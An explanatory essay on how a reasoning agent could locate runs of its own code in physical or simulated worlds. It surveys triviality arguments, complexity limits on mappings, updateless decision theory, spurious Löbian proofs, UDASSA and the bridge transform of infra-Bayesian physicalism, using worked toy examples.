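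Now suppose someone leaves a printout of *M*'s code next to the clock. The mapping no longer has to contain *M*, because it can locate the printout and the clock and include an interpreter for the programming language, which might take 3,000 bits in total. If a dial supplies the starting data, the mapping also gets the counterfactuals right, at least when we treat *M*'s state as a single item. Although the printout does nothing while the clock ticks, this mapping easily passes the length test.

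### Counting the work

A limit on computing cost would exclude the printout. The idea comes from Aaronson's response, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), to the claim that a waterfall plays chess. If the laws of physics are reversible, different initial states of the waterfall lead to different final states. If *n* initial states *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub> lead to the final states *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>*n*</sub>, and σ is any rearrangement of the numbers from 1 to *n*, we can label each *s<sub>i</sub>* as *i* and each *t<sub>i</sub>* as σ(*i*). Under this labeling, the waterfall computes σ, which could stand for a program that plays chess.

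Aaronson argues that to choose a chess move using the waterfall, we would have to encode the position as an initial state, let the water fall, and read the move from the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any procedure for encoding the position and reading the move would itself solve the chess problem. More precisely, he conjectures that for any chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good program, with similar time and memory requirements, that doesn't consult it.

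Aaronson requires a "reasonable" encoding of the waterfall's states. One could object that this assumes his conclusion, but he replies that every computational problem has the same requirement. Factoring would be trivial if people wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors, but nobody would call that a fast way to factor. Similarly, if the encoding of the waterfall's states already contains the solution to the chess problem, we are no longer just simulating a waterfall.

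The mapping also has to be weaker than the computation we want to find. Computer scientists face the same issue when they compare problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's size. If translating one problem into another may also take polynomial time, the translator can solve the first problem itself and ignore the second, which makes the comparison uninformative. A common solution is to limit the translator's working memory to a small multiple of log *n* bits for an input of *n* bits. For a million-bit input, log *n* is about 20, so the translator can keep track of only a few positions in the input. Aaronson recommends a similar restriction for claims that a waterfall performs a computation. The restriction still seems to allow the mappings that real computers need, since following a pointer through virtual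 memory takes very little working memory.

Aaronson's argument concerns final answers, but a reasoner looking for a run of its own code also cares about the intermediate steps. The toy agent G deliberates for 99 steps before lighting its lamp, while the box with a delay switch and a roll of paper lights its lamp at the same moment without deliberating. The answer is easy to read from either lamp, so to exclude the box we have to limit the computation allowed for decoding each intermediate state. We can read G's state after 40 steps directly from its chip's memory, but to work it out from the roll of paper we have to run G for 40 steps.

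The following table applies both limits to *M*'s state after a billion steps.

| How we find the state | Length of mapping | Work for one reading | Short enough? | Cheap enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the processor's memory cells | 2,000 bits | About 1,000 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Look it up in Putnam's list | 10<sup>12</sup> bits | About 1,000 steps | No | Yes |
| Read the clock and run *M* | 11,000 bits | A billion steps | No | No |
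| Read the clock and run the printout | 3,000 bits | A billion steps | Yes | No |

A reasoner therefore needs both limits. Combining them into a single number may not work. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity, for instance, adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time. A billion steps add only 30 bits, so the printout would still pass.

### Short computations

Limiting the work a mapping may take doesn't help exclude contrived mappings when the computation is very short. Reading G's answer from a lamp takes about as much work as copying or flipping a bit. The length test is even worse here, because two bits are enough to specify one of G's four behaviours and no mapping from a real chip is that short, so the inequality would exclude a chip that really does run G.

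A similar problem affects some very long computations, because complexity theory describes how the resources needed grow with the size of the problem. Computing perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10<sup>60</sup> steps, but that number is fixed, so strictly the theory implies nothing about it. Aaronson discusses this objection in connection with what a person can be said to know, and replies that huge constants rarely invalidate such arguments in practice, so we can trust the growth rates until we have a reason not to.

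He also points out that a single question belongs to many families of questions. Whether 432,150 is composite is hard as a case of "is this large number composite?" but easy as a case of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?". A reasoner has a natural family to use, which is its own program run on all possible inputs and for all running times.

I think the best reply to the problem of short computations is that the reasoners we care about are long programs with long runs. It does little harm if two steps of G occur in every rock, as long as a billion steps of a planning program don't. But a large program that has just started has had a short run too, and a printout and a clock would pass both tests as an implementation of its first ten steps. To exclude them, we would have to require that the same mapping still take little computation if the run continued.

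### Which language, and where to draw the line?

The value of *K* depends on the universal computer we choose. Switching computers changes *K* by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that simulates one computer on the other. This constant eventually becomes unimportant for Putnam's list, which grows with every step, but it can matter for the shortest program for his mapping, which doesn't grow. In our example, that program is 9,000 bits longer than the one for the processor's mapping, and a language with *M* built in as a single instruction would remove most or all of that gap.

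*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues that simplicity is a property of form, while generalisation is a property of function, so any correlation between them in interactive settings depends on interpretation. This weakens the case for expecting a mapping to extend correctly to new cases just because it is short.

A reasoner's best reply is that it already needs a language to weigh physical hypotheses and can use the same one for mappings. This doesn't show that the language is right, but it avoids a second arbitrary choice. A harder problem is that no program can compute *K* in general. A reasoner can show that a mapping is short by finding a short program for it, but it usually can't prove that no short mapping from a rock exists.

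The threshold also looks arbitrary, because it accepts a mapping of 9,999 bits but rejects one of 10,001. Millhouse's graded account avoids this problem, and a reasoner could follow him by giving each mapping a weight that halves with every extra bit, as a universal prior does with programs. The exact cut-off matters less for a limit on computing steps, because a thousand steps and a billion are so far apart.

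Some real computers may be borderline cases for a simplicity test. David Joslin argued in 2006 that common features such as virtual memory make the mapping from hardware to software very complicated, which suggests that the test would reject ordinary programs. Millhouse, in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations*, replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. One of Joslin's cases is a computer worm that calculates digits of π, doing a few steps on each computer before moving to the next with the digits so far. Millhouse thinks the worm's computation on each computer would meet his criterion. But a mapping that covers the whole run must either list every computer on the route, which takes more bits with each move, or include a rule for recognising the worm's code.

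### Mallah's limits on structure

Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, limits the structure of mappings instead of their length. He generalises Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata and requires the physical system to have its own labelled parts. In quantum mechanics, for example, he describes the system in terms of positions and doesn't allow a switch to other basis states. The computation's variables must be independent of one another, and their labels must come from the physical labels.

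A long chain of bits with a single 1 that moves one place along at each step shows why labels matter. If we could relabel the places freely, we could give each place a list of coordinates instead of one number, then treat the coordinates as separate variables. With the right lists, these variables would follow any program as the 1 moved. Mallah forbids this because the chain has only one physical index. On a real two-dimensional grid, the row and column of a single 1 do count as two variables.

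Mallah also forbids letting the time at which we read a system depend on its state. A digital clock eventually passes through all its states, so if we could choose reading times that way, we could make it follow any rule. With reading times fixed in advance so that the clock advances by *k* between readings, state C always leads to C + *k*, whatever the program requires.

A table is acceptable if it is part of the machine. Mallah counts a computer that looks up each successor state in a huge table as a genuine implementation, provided it doesn't skip any steps. Putnam's list is different because it is part of the mapping.

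Mallah claims that his independence rule also excludes Chalmers's system in which every region copies all the others. The rule requires that a value can't be inferred from the physical variables that determine the other values, and in that system every value can be inferred from any one region. But the rule seems to exclude ordinary machines too. After one step of the three-cell chip, we can infer from the reading and the setting whether the lamp is lit, so the lamp cell isn't independent if we apply the rule literally.

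These restrictions avoid depending on a programming language, but they make the answer depend on how the hypothesis labels the world. Mallah accepts that the same bits can implement two separate variables when they are labeled with two indices but not with one, though he grants this may seem odd. If a world program stored a grid on a one-dimensional tape, the reasoner would have to decide which labels are physical.

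### Neither more nor less information

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini limit the information that a mapping can add or remove. In *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, they summarise the main condition of their 2024 book, physical-computational equivalence. A system's physical states must carry exactly the same information about the evolving computation as the computational states they map onto.

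The box that prints 0 and keeps a notebook shows how this could work. Suppose the prime tester finishes with 7, clears its memory and goes on to another number. The notebook still contains the 7, so the box's physical state contains more information about the computation's history than the tester's state does. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book rejects a triviality argument modelled on Chalmers's because its mapping violates equivalence, even though it gets the states and transitions right.

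In *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism*, Curtis-Trudel doubts that we need such a general condition. Counting isn't trivial just because the same pile is one deck or fifty-two cards, depending on what we want to count. Anderson and Piccinini reply that both counts reflect a real division of the pile into parts, whereas the groupings in triviality arguments capture nothing about a system's structure or dynamics.

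However, equivalence may not exclude enough. Suppose G never loses information, so that each of its states determines the sensor's first reading and the number of steps so far. A box that stores only the first reading and a step count then has exactly one physical state for each state of G. The two carry the same information, yet after the first reading the box only counts steps. In their reply to Marcin Miłkowski's commentary, *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, Anderson and Piccinini mention a further requirement that distinct physical states map onto each value of each variable. This presumably excludes the box if G's state has several parts, much as Chalmers's requirement of distinct regions would.

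The same reply describes a condition closer to Aaronson's argument. A system is usable for a computation only if it does all the computational work itself, leaving none to the devices that encode its inputs or read its outputs. This would exclude the printout and the clock. But Anderson and Piccinini don't require usability for implementation, since a machine could be too large for anyone to use and still compute. (Kersten's review at one point lists usability among the minimal requirements, which conflicts with what they say here.) A reasoner could drop the requirement that someone be able to use the system and keep the ban on outside work, but it would then need a limit like Aaronson's on how much work a mapping may do.

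## How can an agent be found inside the programs of a universal prior?

If the allowed mappings are suitably limited, a reasoner can check whether one stretch of one world runs its code. A reasoner with a universal prior has to consider every world program, giving shorter ones more weight, and work out which of them run its code and on which inputs.

Searching each world program for the text of the agent's code misses nearly every case we care about. If the toy agent G runs on a chip in a world like ours, the world program contains the laws of physics and perhaps a description of the early universe. G appears only when the program runs, after billions of simulated years, as a pattern of voltages. Even a world program that uses G as a subroutine may contain it in another language, or compiled and merged with the surrounding code. The search can also find the text in a comment, which the program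 never executes.

### No procedure settles every case

Suppose we agree on a criterion that we can check for any finite stretch of a run. The reasoner can then run a world program and check for G as it goes. If the world ever runs G, the reasoner will eventually find out, but if G hasn't appeared after a trillion steps, it might still appear later.

No procedure can determine for every world program whether it ever runs G, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. Take any program *H*, and build a world program that first runs *H* and then runs G on input 0. This world program reaches G exactly when *H* halts. A procedure that worked for every world program could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

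The argument has a gap, since *H* might run G even if it never halts. If the agent is a long planning program, we can close the gap by restricting *H* to very simple programs that try whole numbers in an equation and halt if they find a solution. A criterion that counted this arithmetic as running a planner would already be trivial. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed a proof that no procedure can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution.

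The reasoner can still add up the weights of the worlds in which it has found a run so far. This total never falls and approaches the true value, but the reasoner never knows how far off it is. Prediction is harder because it needs a ratio, such as the weight of worlds that run G on 1 divided by the weight of worlds that run G at all, and a ratio of two rising totals can keep moving up and down. Checking only the first *t* steps of each world makes each case decidable, but the reasoner then ignores every world in which it first appears after step *t*.

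Even with a perfect yes-or-no test, G could give far more weight to a program that predicts nothing than to ordinary physics. A short program called a dovetailer runs all programs, giving one step to the first, then a step each to the first two, and so on. It therefore runs G on every input. These runs have the right causal structure, so a good criterion has to count them. Suppose the dovetailer takes 500 bits, compared with Hutter's guess of 160,000 bits (20,000 bytes) for known physics. If G keeps every world that runs it on the percepts it has received, and weights these worlds only by program length, the dovetailer starts with 2<sup>159,500</sup> times the weight of ordinary physics. No percept can rule it out, and it gives G no basis for predicting the next one.

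A reasoner could avoid this by not asking where it is, or by counting the bits needed to specify its location. The computer engineer Wei Dai has proposed both.

### Asking what depends on the output

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) considers a program S that has access to its own source code, has received an input X, and must choose an output. If S returned Y instead of Z, any program that calls S on X would receive Y. A program that calls a different subroutine with the same behaviour would also receive Y, and a program whose subroutine returns only the first bit of S's output would receive the first bit of Y. So the choice has consequences even in programs that contain no copy of S.

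In the resulting theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent has a list of world programs and a utility function over their histories. A subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" estimates the probability of each combination *E* of histories, supposing that the agent outputs Y. The agent chooses the output with the highest expected utility.

A later version chooses the agent's whole behaviour *f* in advance, instead of one output at a time. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula

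$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the histories *E* if the agent behaves as *f* specifies. G has only four possible behaviours (a, b), so we can write out what each would lead to in a few worlds.

| World | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | The lamp depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor taped, reads 0 | dark | dark | lit | lit | a |
| Bright light, sensor reads 1 | dark | lit | dark | lit | b |
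| Dead battery | dark | dark | dark | dark | neither |
| Two chips, lamp lit if their outputs differ | dark | lit | lit | dark | both |

Under UDT's implicit criterion, a world contains the agent wherever the world's history depends on the agent's output. This gives the right answers here, whatever language the world programs are written in. In Dai's first description, the AI does search a world program for every call to S with input X. But the formula doesn't use a list of these calls, and the search would miss the equivalent subroutines.

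UDT keeps every world on the list when a percept arrives. The agent can ignore a world that doesn't depend on its output for the current input, because that world contributes equally to every option. Dai shows with an urn of five red and five white balls that such an agent can still learn. The world program draws the balls one by one, calls S before each draw to get the probability of red, and adds up a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. The best policy is to return the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Bayesian updating gives the same probabilities, but S can find them without working out which run of the world program it is in.

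The example works because the world program scores the agent's predictions. If nothing the agent cares about depends on its predictions, UDT gives it no reason to predict well and no answer about what it will see.

The criterion also misses some runs. Suppose G reads the sensor, deliberates for 99 steps, and would set the lamp at step 100, but someone always cuts the power after step 99. The world's history is the same whatever G's output would have been, so under UDT the world contains no instance of G. Yet the chip read the sensor and did nearly all the computing, and G would presumably want to count this among the situations it might be in.

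The reverse problem is that a world can depend on more than the agent's output. In a 2010 message that Dai later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a predictor simulates the agent for 10<sup>100</sup> steps and rewards it only if the simulation has made a certain choice by then. The agent has 10<sup>200</sup> free steps. A UDT agent considers only the consequences of its final output, so it may think for too long. Dai concluded that many properties of a computation besides its output can affect the environment. Soares's thermometer is another example.

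### Proofs that make themselves true

Vladimir Slepnev replaced mathematical intuition with a search for proofs. In the setup of Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the world is a deterministic program that calls the agent and returns a utility. As Benson-Tilsen (2014) describes the model, the agent *A* uses a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, to look for proofs of statements of the form

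$$A(U)=a\;\rightarrow\;U(A)=u$$

where *U* is the world program, *a* an action and *u* a utility. The agent then takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility. If the world runs the agent only at the level of simulated atoms, a proof may still exist, though it would be absurdly long.

The problem is that the arrow is a material conditional, so "if *p* then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false. If the agent doesn't take an action, every statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, then *q*" is true, whatever *q* is.

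Suppose a world gives G 10 points if its lamp is lit and 5 if it is dark, so G should output 1. Let φ be the statement "output 0 leads to 5, and output 1 leads to 0". If G found a proof of φ before deciding, it would output 0 and receive 5. The first half of φ would then be true, and so would the second half, because G did not output 1. The proof would be valid, but G would receive 5 points fewer than if it had output 1.

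Benja Fallenstein first pointed out this danger, and Slepnev constructed a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent accepts proofs from outside, checks them, and acts on a valid proof that some action is best. A malicious proof searcher supplies the proof. Applied to the lamp, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. The searcher looks for a proof of φ and gives it to G if it finds one.
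2. If φ has a proof, G will therefore output 0, which makes φ true.
3. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement.

So φ does have a proof, the searcher finds it, and G gets 5 instead of 10.

One repair has the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some action, and take that action if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, no such proof can exist, so the agent can't rule out any option in advance. But this doesn't remove every misleading conditional. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case where the agent receives 5 unless it outputs 1. If it outputs 1, it receives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent outputs 1 if Peano arithmetic proves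 that doing so leads to 10, and otherwise outputs 2.

We can prove that output 1 leads to 0. Suppose the agent outputs 1. Then Peano arithmetic proves that output 1 leads to 10. It also proves that the agent outputs 1, since this only requires checking the first proof. So it proves that the result is 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and the result is 0.

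Every step is valid, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that the agent won't output 1, so the repair wouldn't help. But nearly all mathematicians believe that arithmetic is consistent, and its consistency can't depend on what this agent does. If the agent had output 1, it should have received 10. The post argues for trusting this intuition over the provable conditional.

A reasoner looking for itself can seem to find itself in a rock because of spurious conditionals. If G can prove that it outputs 0, it can also prove "if G outputs 1, the rock explodes", because the condition is false. The rock's history then seems to depend on G, without the contrived mapping that Putnam needed to get this result. Dai's original formula uses probabilities instead of proofs, but it relies on mathematical intuition to distinguish real dependence from spurious dependence, and Dai lists mathematical uncertainty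 as an open problem.

### Counting the cost of the location

Dai's earlier idea came from discussions in the late 1990s on the "everything-list", a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. Hal Finney summarised it in *UD + ASSA* (2005). The idea, often called UDASSA, combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption", under which you reason as if your present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments.

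In Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, everything that exists is a pattern of information, including universes and moments of an observer's experience. The measure of a pattern *x* is the probability that a universal computer *U* prints it when given a random program:

$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

An observer should expect to be a pattern with high measure. Finney suspects that for observers like us, most of this measure comes from programs with two parts. The first part, *q*, creates a universe, and the second part, *s*, picks the observer out of it. Each pair adds 2<sup>−(ℓ(*q*)+ℓ(*s*))</sup> to the measure.

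Hutter uses the same sum of lengths to select a single best theory of everything. UDASSA instead adds up the contributions of all the pairs and treats the total as the probability of being that observer. To apply UDASSA to a program like G, let *x* be the contents of G's memory, including its percepts. A world then contains G to the extent that a short program can read *x* out of the world's history.

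In *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), Finney pointed out that a system then contributes some amount to a given mind, rather than simply being conscious or not. A vat of water contributes almost nothing, because selecting the molecular collisions that match the firing of Finney's neurons would in practice take a full neural simulation. The dovetailer stops being a problem, as the program that writes out every number did, because pointing to one of its runs of G takes about as many bits as writing out G and its input.

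The loophole is that the extractor can run G's computation itself. Suppose the world is a program that prints only zeros, and *s* ignores that output, runs G's code, and prints the contents of G's memory. This pair contributes to G's measure even though nothing resembling G happens in the world.

Under length weighting, this route contributes much more to the measure of some observers than others. The machine *M* from the discussion of mappings takes 10,000 bits to write out and 2,000 bits to find on a real processor. With Hutter's guess for physics, the route through the real world takes 162,000 bits, while the route through the world of zeros takes little more than 10,000. So when *M* has just started, the world of zeros contributes about 2<sup>152,000</sup> times as much to its measure as the physical world.

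Percepts can reverse this. An extractor that ignores the world has to specify every percept in *M*'s memory itself, while a simulated world already produces the regularities among them. On these figures, the physical route is shorter once physics saves more than 152,000 bits, or 19 kilobytes, in describing what *M* has seen. (Random events take bits to specify on either route, and a shorter program for physics would lower the threshold.) A person's memory presumably contains far more than that. The loophole therefore mostly disappears for experienced observers, but it remains for a small program with an empty memory, which would conclude that it probably isn't in a physical world.

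The weighting also doesn't depend on how much computing the extractor does, so a printout of *M*'s code again counts as a run, and the printout contributes more than the processor if it is easier to find. A penalty for running time would help with the printout but not with the dovetailer, because there the world does the computing and the extractor needs only an address. Finney considered penalties for program size, running time and output size, and found all of them somewhat plausible, but saw no unique way to measure a program's contribution.

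UDASSA counts states whether or not they cause one another. Dai (1999), in *consciousness based on information or computation?*, describes a computer that runs an AI program and a second computer that copies the first one's state after every operation. The second machine adds nothing if only computation matters, but UDASSA counts it because an extractor can read the AI's memory from either machine. For the same reason, UDASSA counts a recording of G's states, even though changing one frame of the recording has no effect on the next.

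Finney saw a further difficulty with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits into branches at every quantum event. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), he argued that specifying one branch takes so many bits that such a universe contributes essentially nothing to anyone's measure. An extractor that wrote out the observer would then be shorter, and the loophole would apply to ordinary people too. Finney considered abandoning many worlds in favour of a universe whose randomness comes from a short pseudo-random program.

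This probably overstates the problem. Very many branches differ only in events that leave no trace in the observer's memory, so they all contain the same pattern *x*, and their contributions add up. The extractor effectively has to specify only the events that affect *x*. But Finney's worry remains to the extent that an observer's existence depended on accidents that nobody could reconstruct from her memory.

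Like the simplicity test for mappings, UDASSA depends on the choice of universal computer. Finney had proposed such a test years before, and he recalls in *Re: Qualia and the Galactic Loony Bin* (1999) that critics defeated it by pointing out that it depends on this choice and that *K* is uncomputable. Dai gave up UDASSA partly because nothing seemed to make one universal computer the right choice.

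### Scoring programs inside a world

Orseau and Ring approached the problem from the designer's side in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They imagine that a designer may write a string of at most *l* bits into the memory of the machine that computes the universe. The universe then runs this string, and may also alter or erase it. In simplified form, the best agent is

$$\pi^*=\underset{\pi\,:\,\ell(\pi)\le l}{\arg\max}\;\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\,u\mid \pi_1=\pi\,\big]$$

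where π<sub>1</sub> is the string at the first step, ρ is a probability distribution over what happens next, and *u* is the utility of the result.

Here the designer stipulates which of the world's bits are the agent at the start. The formula works even if those bits are on a disk that nothing ever reads. Every string then gets the same score, which is correct because the choice of string makes no difference. But a program that is already running can't use the formula to locate itself, because ρ has to include that location. If another machine copies the program and wipes the original, the designer can use the formula to judge whether that was good or bad, but not to identify which bits are now the agent.

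Kosoy objected that this proposal allows any probability distribution and includes nothing like Solomonoff induction. Her own proposal, *Updateless Intelligence Metrics in the Multiverse* (2014), uses a Solomonoff-like measure over worlds. In outline, a program's score is the expected utility of the world, conditional on the program having a particular input-output behaviour. This definition doesn't require anyone to specify where in the world the program is. Supposing a different behaviour changes what we should expect to happen in worlds that run the program, but not in worlds unrelated to it.

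The implicit criterion is thus correlation between the program's behaviour and the world, as judged by someone who hasn't yet worked out what the program does. This avoids the worst problems with spurious proofs, because a statement of conditional probability isn't automatically true when its condition is false. But the judge has to remain uncertain about the program's behaviour. Anyone can quickly work out what the one-bit G does, and three of its four behaviours then have probability zero, so expectations conditional on them are undefined.

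Correlation can also exist when we would not say the program is being run. Suppose G ignores its sensor and outputs 1 exactly when the trillionth digit of π is odd. For someone who doesn't know the digit, a calculator that displays whether it is odd is perfectly correlated with G. By Kosoy's 2014 criterion, the calculator's world contains G, even if the calculator uses a different method and has no sensor that could give G a percept.

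## How does the bridge transform decide which computations a universe runs?

Kosoy's 2014 metric used ordinary probabilities, conditional on what a program would do. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which she and Appel published in 2021, also compares a program's possible outputs but uses a different kind of uncertainty. In Kosoy's summary for Filan, a universe runs a computation when the counterfactuals in which the computation has different outputs look physically different. If they look the same, we can't be sure the universe is running it. The bridge transform turns this idea into a definition.

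### Beliefs about programs and physics

A computational universe assigns an output, correct or not, to every program under consideration. If the toy agent G is the only program, there are four computational universes, one for each behaviour (a, b), where a is G's output on 0 and b is its output on 1. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all computational universes, which they keep finite. Even a program that never halts gets an output. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent never receives evidence about that output and remains uncertain about it.

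Φ is the set of physical states. A state can be a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe quantum fields and another tennis balls. In a lamp world, the two states dark and lit are enough.

A hypothesis is a joint belief about pairs (*y*, *x*), where *y* is a computational universe and *x* is a physical state. For example, the belief "The lamp is lit if b is 1 and dark if b is 0" connects physics to G's output without specifying that output.

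Normally such a belief would be a single probability distribution. Kosoy and Appel instead use Knightian uncertainty, a set of probability assignments with no weights for how likely each one is. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the lowest worst-case expected loss over this set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* describes a similar account by Walley, in which a person's confidence in a claim may have bounds, such as 0.8 and 0.9, that describe it only incompletely.

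The average of the set can do worse than the set itself. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a pattern and the odd-numbered ones don't match anything the agent has considered. A Bayesian agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits, because its errors about the odd bits distort its comparison of hypotheses. An agent that makes no assumptions about the odd bits doesn't have this problem.

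The members of the set are contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. A set of contributions counts as a belief if it is not empty, includes its own limits and every mixture of its members, and includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. A hypothesis must also include at least one contribution whose weights add up to exactly 1. If G is totally uncertain about its behaviour, its belief includes every contribution on the four possibilities.

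### The definition

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis Θ about pairs (*y*, *x*) and returns a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the physical universe has realised that output. If α is all of Γ, the physical universe has realised nothing.

Kosoy and Appel define the transform, Br(Θ), by saying which contributions θ belong to it. There are two conditions:

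1. θ gives weight only to triples in which *y* is a member of α.
2. For every function *s* from Γ to Γ,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\Big(\chi_{y\in\alpha}\cdot(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\theta\Big)\in\Theta$$

Read from the inside out, the formula first applies *s*, which replaces each computational universe *y* with another one, *s*(*y*), and leaves α and *x* unchanged. Next, χ deletes the weight of any triple whose new computational universe is not in α. Then pr drops α, which leaves weights on pairs, and these must form a contribution that the original hypothesis allows. The hypothesis must therefore still allow the result when we change the outputs of programs in any way that keeps the facts fixed by physics.

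When a hypothesis only specifies which pairs are possible, the condition reduces to requiring that every member of α be possible together with *x*, because *s* can send *y* to any member of α.

Kosoy and Appel say that this reading is not what originally led them to the definition. They justify it mainly by its mathematical properties.

### Five lamps

Suppose a bright light shines on G's sensor, so the sensor reads 1, and the lamp shows G's output. G is totally uncertain about its own behaviour. If the lamp is lit, the only possible behaviours are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the largest permitted α contains just these two. In both, b is 1, but a differs. The world must therefore realise G's output on 1, but not necessarily its output on 0.

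We can apply the same rule to other lamps. In each row, the physical state consists of the lamp alone.

| World | Lamp | Largest permitted α | What the world must realise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright light, lamp shows b | lit | (0, 1), (1, 1) | G's output on 1 |
| Taped sensor, lamp shows a | dark | (0, 0), (0, 1) | G's output on 0 |
| Dead battery | dark | all four | Nothing |
| Lamp lit if a and b differ | lit | (0, 1), (1, 0) | Only that the outputs differ |
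| Lamp lit if a and b are both 1 | dark | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | Only that at least one output is 0 |

The lamp is dark in both the taped world and the dead-battery world, but only the taped world realises an output. The transform can distinguish the two because their hypotheses pair the dark lamp with different behaviours.

The last two rows show why Kosoy and Appel use sets of computational universes instead of a list of running programs. A physical state can fix a relation between two outputs without fixing either of them. What it fixes can also depend on the outputs. If the lamp in the last row were lit, α could contain only (1, 1), and the world would realise both outputs.

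The table gives the largest sets because the definition also permits smaller ones. Even in the dead-battery world, α could contain a single behaviour, so the transform can establish that a program must be running but can't establish that a program isn't running.

### A lamp that is only partly reliable

Many physical processes depend on a program's output only statistically. If we consider only G's output on input 1, Γ has two members, 0 and 1. Suppose the lamp lights with probability 0.8 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0.

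Kosoy and Appel measure how different these two cases are by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$d_{TV}=\tfrac12\big(|0.8-0.3|+|0.2-0.7|\big)=0.5$$

They prove that the upper probability that the program is unrealised, meaning the highest probability any contribution in the transform gives it, is 1 − *d<sub>TV</sub>*, which is also 0.5 here. The following contribution reaches this value.

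| Weight | *y* | α | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | {0, 1} | lit |
| 0.2 | 0 | {0, 1} | dark |
| 0.5 | 0 | {0} | dark |

If *s* changes nothing, dropping α gives an output of 0 and a lamp that is lit with probability 0.3 and dark with probability 0.7, as the hypothesis requires. If *s* changes the output to 1, the third row disappears, because 1 is not in {0}. This leaves an output of 1 with weight 0.3 on lit and 0.2 on dark. The hypothesis allows 0.8 on lit and 0.2 on dark for that output, so it also allows these smaller weights. Because they add up to 0.5, this step works only if a contribution's weights can add up to less than 1.

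The upper probability can't be any higher. The proof in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* uses functions *s* that send every computational universe to the same one. If *s* sends them all to 0, the weight on "unrealised and lit" is at most 0.3, and if it sends them all to 1, the weight on "unrealised and dark" is at most 0.2.

We could build a lamp with the same statistics using a fair coin. On heads, the lamp ignores G and lights with probability 0.6. On tails, it lights exactly when G outputs 1. The lamp therefore lights with probability 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 if G outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if G outputs 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that any pair of distributions splits in this way into a part that ignores the program and a part that reveals its output.

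### Why a single probability distribution fails

Suppose G has worked out that it copies its input, so its hypothesis allows only the behaviour (0, 1). In the dead-battery world, (0, 1) is then the only possible member of α, so both of G's outputs count as realised even though the lamp doesn't respond to G. Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2. The universe always counts as running this computation, because we already know the result.

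Ordinary Bayesian uncertainty doesn't help much. Suppose the battery is dead and G gives probability ½ to each output on input 1. We can't leave the output unrealised by setting α to {0, 1} throughout, because if *s* sends both outputs to 1, the pair "1 and dark" gets a weight of 1, and the hypothesis allows only ½.

Every contribution in the transform whose total weight is 1 has to treat the output as realised. We can leave the output open only by throwing away at least half of the weight. If a program had a thousand equally likely outputs, leaving them all open would mean throwing away at least 99.9% of the weight.

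Knightian uncertainty avoids this because the set includes a distribution that gives probability 1 to an output of 0, another that gives probability 1 to an output of 1, and every distribution in between. The hypothesis therefore allows whichever output *s* selects.

An agent can keep this uncertainty even if it is able to compute its own output. Kosoy told Filan that the theory is updateless, so the agent chooses its whole policy in advance. The transform applies to the agent's prior hypotheses, which don't have to include what it later works out. But any mathematics built into those hypotheses counts as realised everywhere.

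### Finer descriptions and mixed hypotheses

The transform leaves the original hypothesis intact, since dropping α from Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. It is also idempotent, which means that applying it twice adds nothing. For example, suppose we replace the physical state "lit" with the fact it fixes, "b is 1". Applying the transform again would still return "b is 1" as the most that must be realised. If each application added computations, the extra ones would come from the transform itself and not from the hypothesis.

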